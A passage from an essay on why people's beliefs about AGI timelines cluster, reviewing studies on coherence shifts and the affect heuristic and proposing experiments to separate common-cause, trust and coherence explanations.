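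The last candidate is a general judgement of how powerful AI will be. If someone expects AI to be more like electricity than like a better search engine, that expectation could affect their answers about missing abilities, adoption and growth. But a person may also think AI will be powerful because she has already concluded that scaling works and that companies will adopt AI quickly, in which case the general judgement doesn't explain those conclusions.

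A bundle of beliefs is risky even when they share a legitimate common cause, because an error in that cause can affect them all. Joshi describes an engineer who thinks gravity on the moon is 2.62 m/s² instead of 1.62. Her calculations for the landing all follow sensibly from that figure, so they are all wrong.

### Arguments that shift to fit a verdict

Beliefs might also come together because people adjust them to fit one another. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, had students act as judges in an invented case in which a software company was suing an investor who had posted a negative message about it online shortly before the company went bankrupt. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which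 can be sued for libel, or a telephone system, which can't.

Before they heard about the case, the students rated similar claims one at a time, in separate stories about other companies. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. On a scale from −5 to 5, where positive scores favour Quest, the average ratings were:

| | Before the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
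| 26 students who decided for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| 22 students who decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |

Only 2 of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict were significantly positive before the case, compared with 20 afterwards. Students who thought the message had caused the bankruptcy now also tended to think the internet resembled a newspaper. Three-quarters of the students were highly confident in their verdicts, even though the group had split almost evenly.

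Both sides shifted by similar amounts, and nobody had given the students a reason to want either side to win. So people can start without a favoured conclusion, develop one while thinking about a confusing question, and then see the arguments as fitting it better than they first seemed to.

Holyoak and Simon also tested whether the shift came before the decision or justified it afterward. They told some students to wait for another judge's ruling and had them rate the arguments in the meantime. Most of the shift had already happened by then. But these students had just stated which way they were leaning, and 24 of the 30 later gave the same verdict, so many may already have made up their minds.

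In another experiment, some students read that Smith had a history of harming and libelling companies, and others that he had a history of constructive criticism. Those who read the unflattering version were more likely to decide for Quest (78%, compared with 28% of the others) and to think that the message was unfounded and had caused the collapse. A history of libel is real evidence that a message was unfounded. On the two points where Smith's character was clearly irrelevant, free speech and the comparison with a newspaper, the differences were not statistically significant. Simon and colleagues (2004) therefore overstated the result when they later described it as a shift in all the other inferences, even those barely related or unrelated to Smith's character.

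The first experiment is therefore the better evidence that people adjust unrelated beliefs to fit one another. It is also a reasonable model of how a newcomer to the timeline debate reasons, because a newcomer has to weigh many conflicting arguments with little expertise. It may be a poor model of how a forecaster reasons after years of studying the parts separately.

In a smaller experiment with 19 students, those who had decided for Smith were asked about their first ratings two weeks later and remembered them as averaging −1.32, when the actual average was −0.30. The difference between the two sides' memories fell just short of significance. If the effect is real, forecasters can't rely on memory to tell whether they adopted their beliefs separately or all at once, so they have good reason to write their predictions down.

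### Do people judge AI by how they feel about it?

Feelings could also link beliefs. Useful technologies are not generally safer than useless ones, and may more often be riskier, since few people tolerate something both dangerous and useless. Yet people who think a technology is risky tend to think it has few benefits. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people base both judgements on their overall feeling about the technology.

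Finucane and colleagues tested this on 54 students in Australia, who rated the risks and benefits of 23 things such as pesticides and air travel. Half had about five seconds per rating, which should have made them rely more on feelings. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline significance. In a second study, the researchers gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits, which changed their judgements of both.

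Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale, before and after reading one kind of information:

| What people read | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefits fell by 1.01 |
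| The risks are low | Benefits rose by 0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risks fell by 0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risks fell by 0.14 |

Three of the four results match the theory, but in the last row the perceived risks should have risen. Efendić and colleagues mention a 2019 study that did not find the negative relationship. They emphasise that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. People may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

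A general dislike of large language models would explain the correlation with carbon footprint well. Someone who finds the models distasteful may judge them to be wasteful, unintelligent and overhyped without examining each charge. But a simple version of this theory is a poor fit for the people who worry most about AI. In the 2023 study, the worried group thought explosive economic growth was far more likely than the sceptics did. Growth is only a rough measure of benefit, but people who judged AI by dread alone should have expected less growth than the sceptics did. The worried group seems to think AI will be powerful, whether its effects are good or bad.

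Both camps have reasons to want their beliefs to fit together. If AGI is close, a safety researcher's work matters more and an AI company's shares are worth more. A professor who has spent 30 years on a rival method, or who is known for criticising hype, has something to lose if language models succeed. Eli Lifland once discounted short timelines for a similar reason, but a fair discount would also apply to the sceptics' timelines.

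### Forecasters who don't fit either camp

Joshi exempts people with mixed views from his challenge, and two well-known participants in the timeline debate hold such views. In 2025 Ege Erdil was among the sceptics because he predicted that AGI would arrive late, but he and Tamay Besiroglu had also argued that AI able to replace workers could bring explosive growth. Benson-Tilsen argues against confidence in short timelines but regards AGI as an existential threat, and he set out his doubts in an essay on how to reduce that threat.

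Two people can't show how common such combinations are. People who debate timelines in public have more practice than most at separating the questions, and an organiser looking for an interesting debate will favour unusual views. But many ordinary researchers also agreed with statements from both camps in the surveys by Michael and colleagues and by Field.

Erdil and Benson-Tilsen both depart from the usual bundle by agreeing with the *AI 2027* team that AGI would be enormously powerful but disagreeing about when it will arrive. The sceptics in the 2023 study held nearly the reverse combination. They thought powerful AI very likely this century, but expected humans to remain the main force shaping the future for centuries. So people's views on how powerful AI will be don't determine their timelines, and a theory with a single common cause is probably too simple. At least two causes seem necessary,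 one for beliefs about the speed of progress and another for beliefs about its consequences.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The main explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | If one question gets a decisive answer | Logically unrelated beliefs | If people give their AGI date first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One belief supports another | Only beliefs that depend on it change | Don't correlate | No effect |
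| Common cause | Other beliefs change if the answer is evidence about the cause | Correlate only if they share the cause | No effect |
| Trust in the same people | Other beliefs change once trusted people change theirs | Correlate | Little effect |
| Pressure for coherence | Other beliefs change even without a link | Correlate if they seem to favour the same side | Beliefs fit the date more closely |

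Experienced forecasters look fairly disciplined on the first test. METR's November report changed Tom Davidson's view of one step in the research feedback loop much more than his view of another. In April, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo likewise moved their dates for automated coding but barely changed their estimates for the later steps. Unlike most people with an opinion about AGI, these forecasters write down a separate estimate for each part, which encourages this discipline.

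It is hard to tell a common cause from pressure for coherence using news like METR's, because such news is relevant to so many beliefs. Researchers would need news relevant to only one belief. For example, they could tell forecasters that a change in billing rules had led hospitals to adopt AI much faster than expected. This is evidence about diffusion, but hardly any about whether larger models will learn to plan. If it made the forecasters more confident in scaling, the most likely explanation would be pressure for coherence.

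The carbon footprint result is the best evidence for the second test, and it shows that some unrelated beliefs correlate. This is evidence against logical links being the whole explanation, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right. Trust in the same people has more direct support. Members of both groups in the 2023 study expected to learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds, and Lifland thought he had moved his date in 2024 partly because of the people he was spending time with. Trust is therefore a more likely explanation than pressure for coherence when beliefs have no logical link, at least until somebody runs a coherence experiment on AI forecasters.

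The third test would be the cheapest, but there don't seem to be any published results for AGI dates. Half the participants would give their date first and then answer questions about scaling, intelligence, missing capabilities and diffusion. The other half would answer those questions first, ideally a week earlier and without knowing that a question about AGI was coming. The political survey that Joshi cites took a similar precaution by asking about political identity near the end, and its correlations were still strong.

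If beliefs about diffusion correlated with AGI dates at 0.5 when participants were asked for the date first and at 0.3 when they were asked for it last, researchers would need about 550 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. LEAP's original panel of 339 experts would be too small on its own. The organisers could add members of the public, who have probably had less practice at treating these questions separately, but they would have to analyse the two groups separately to learn anything about experts.
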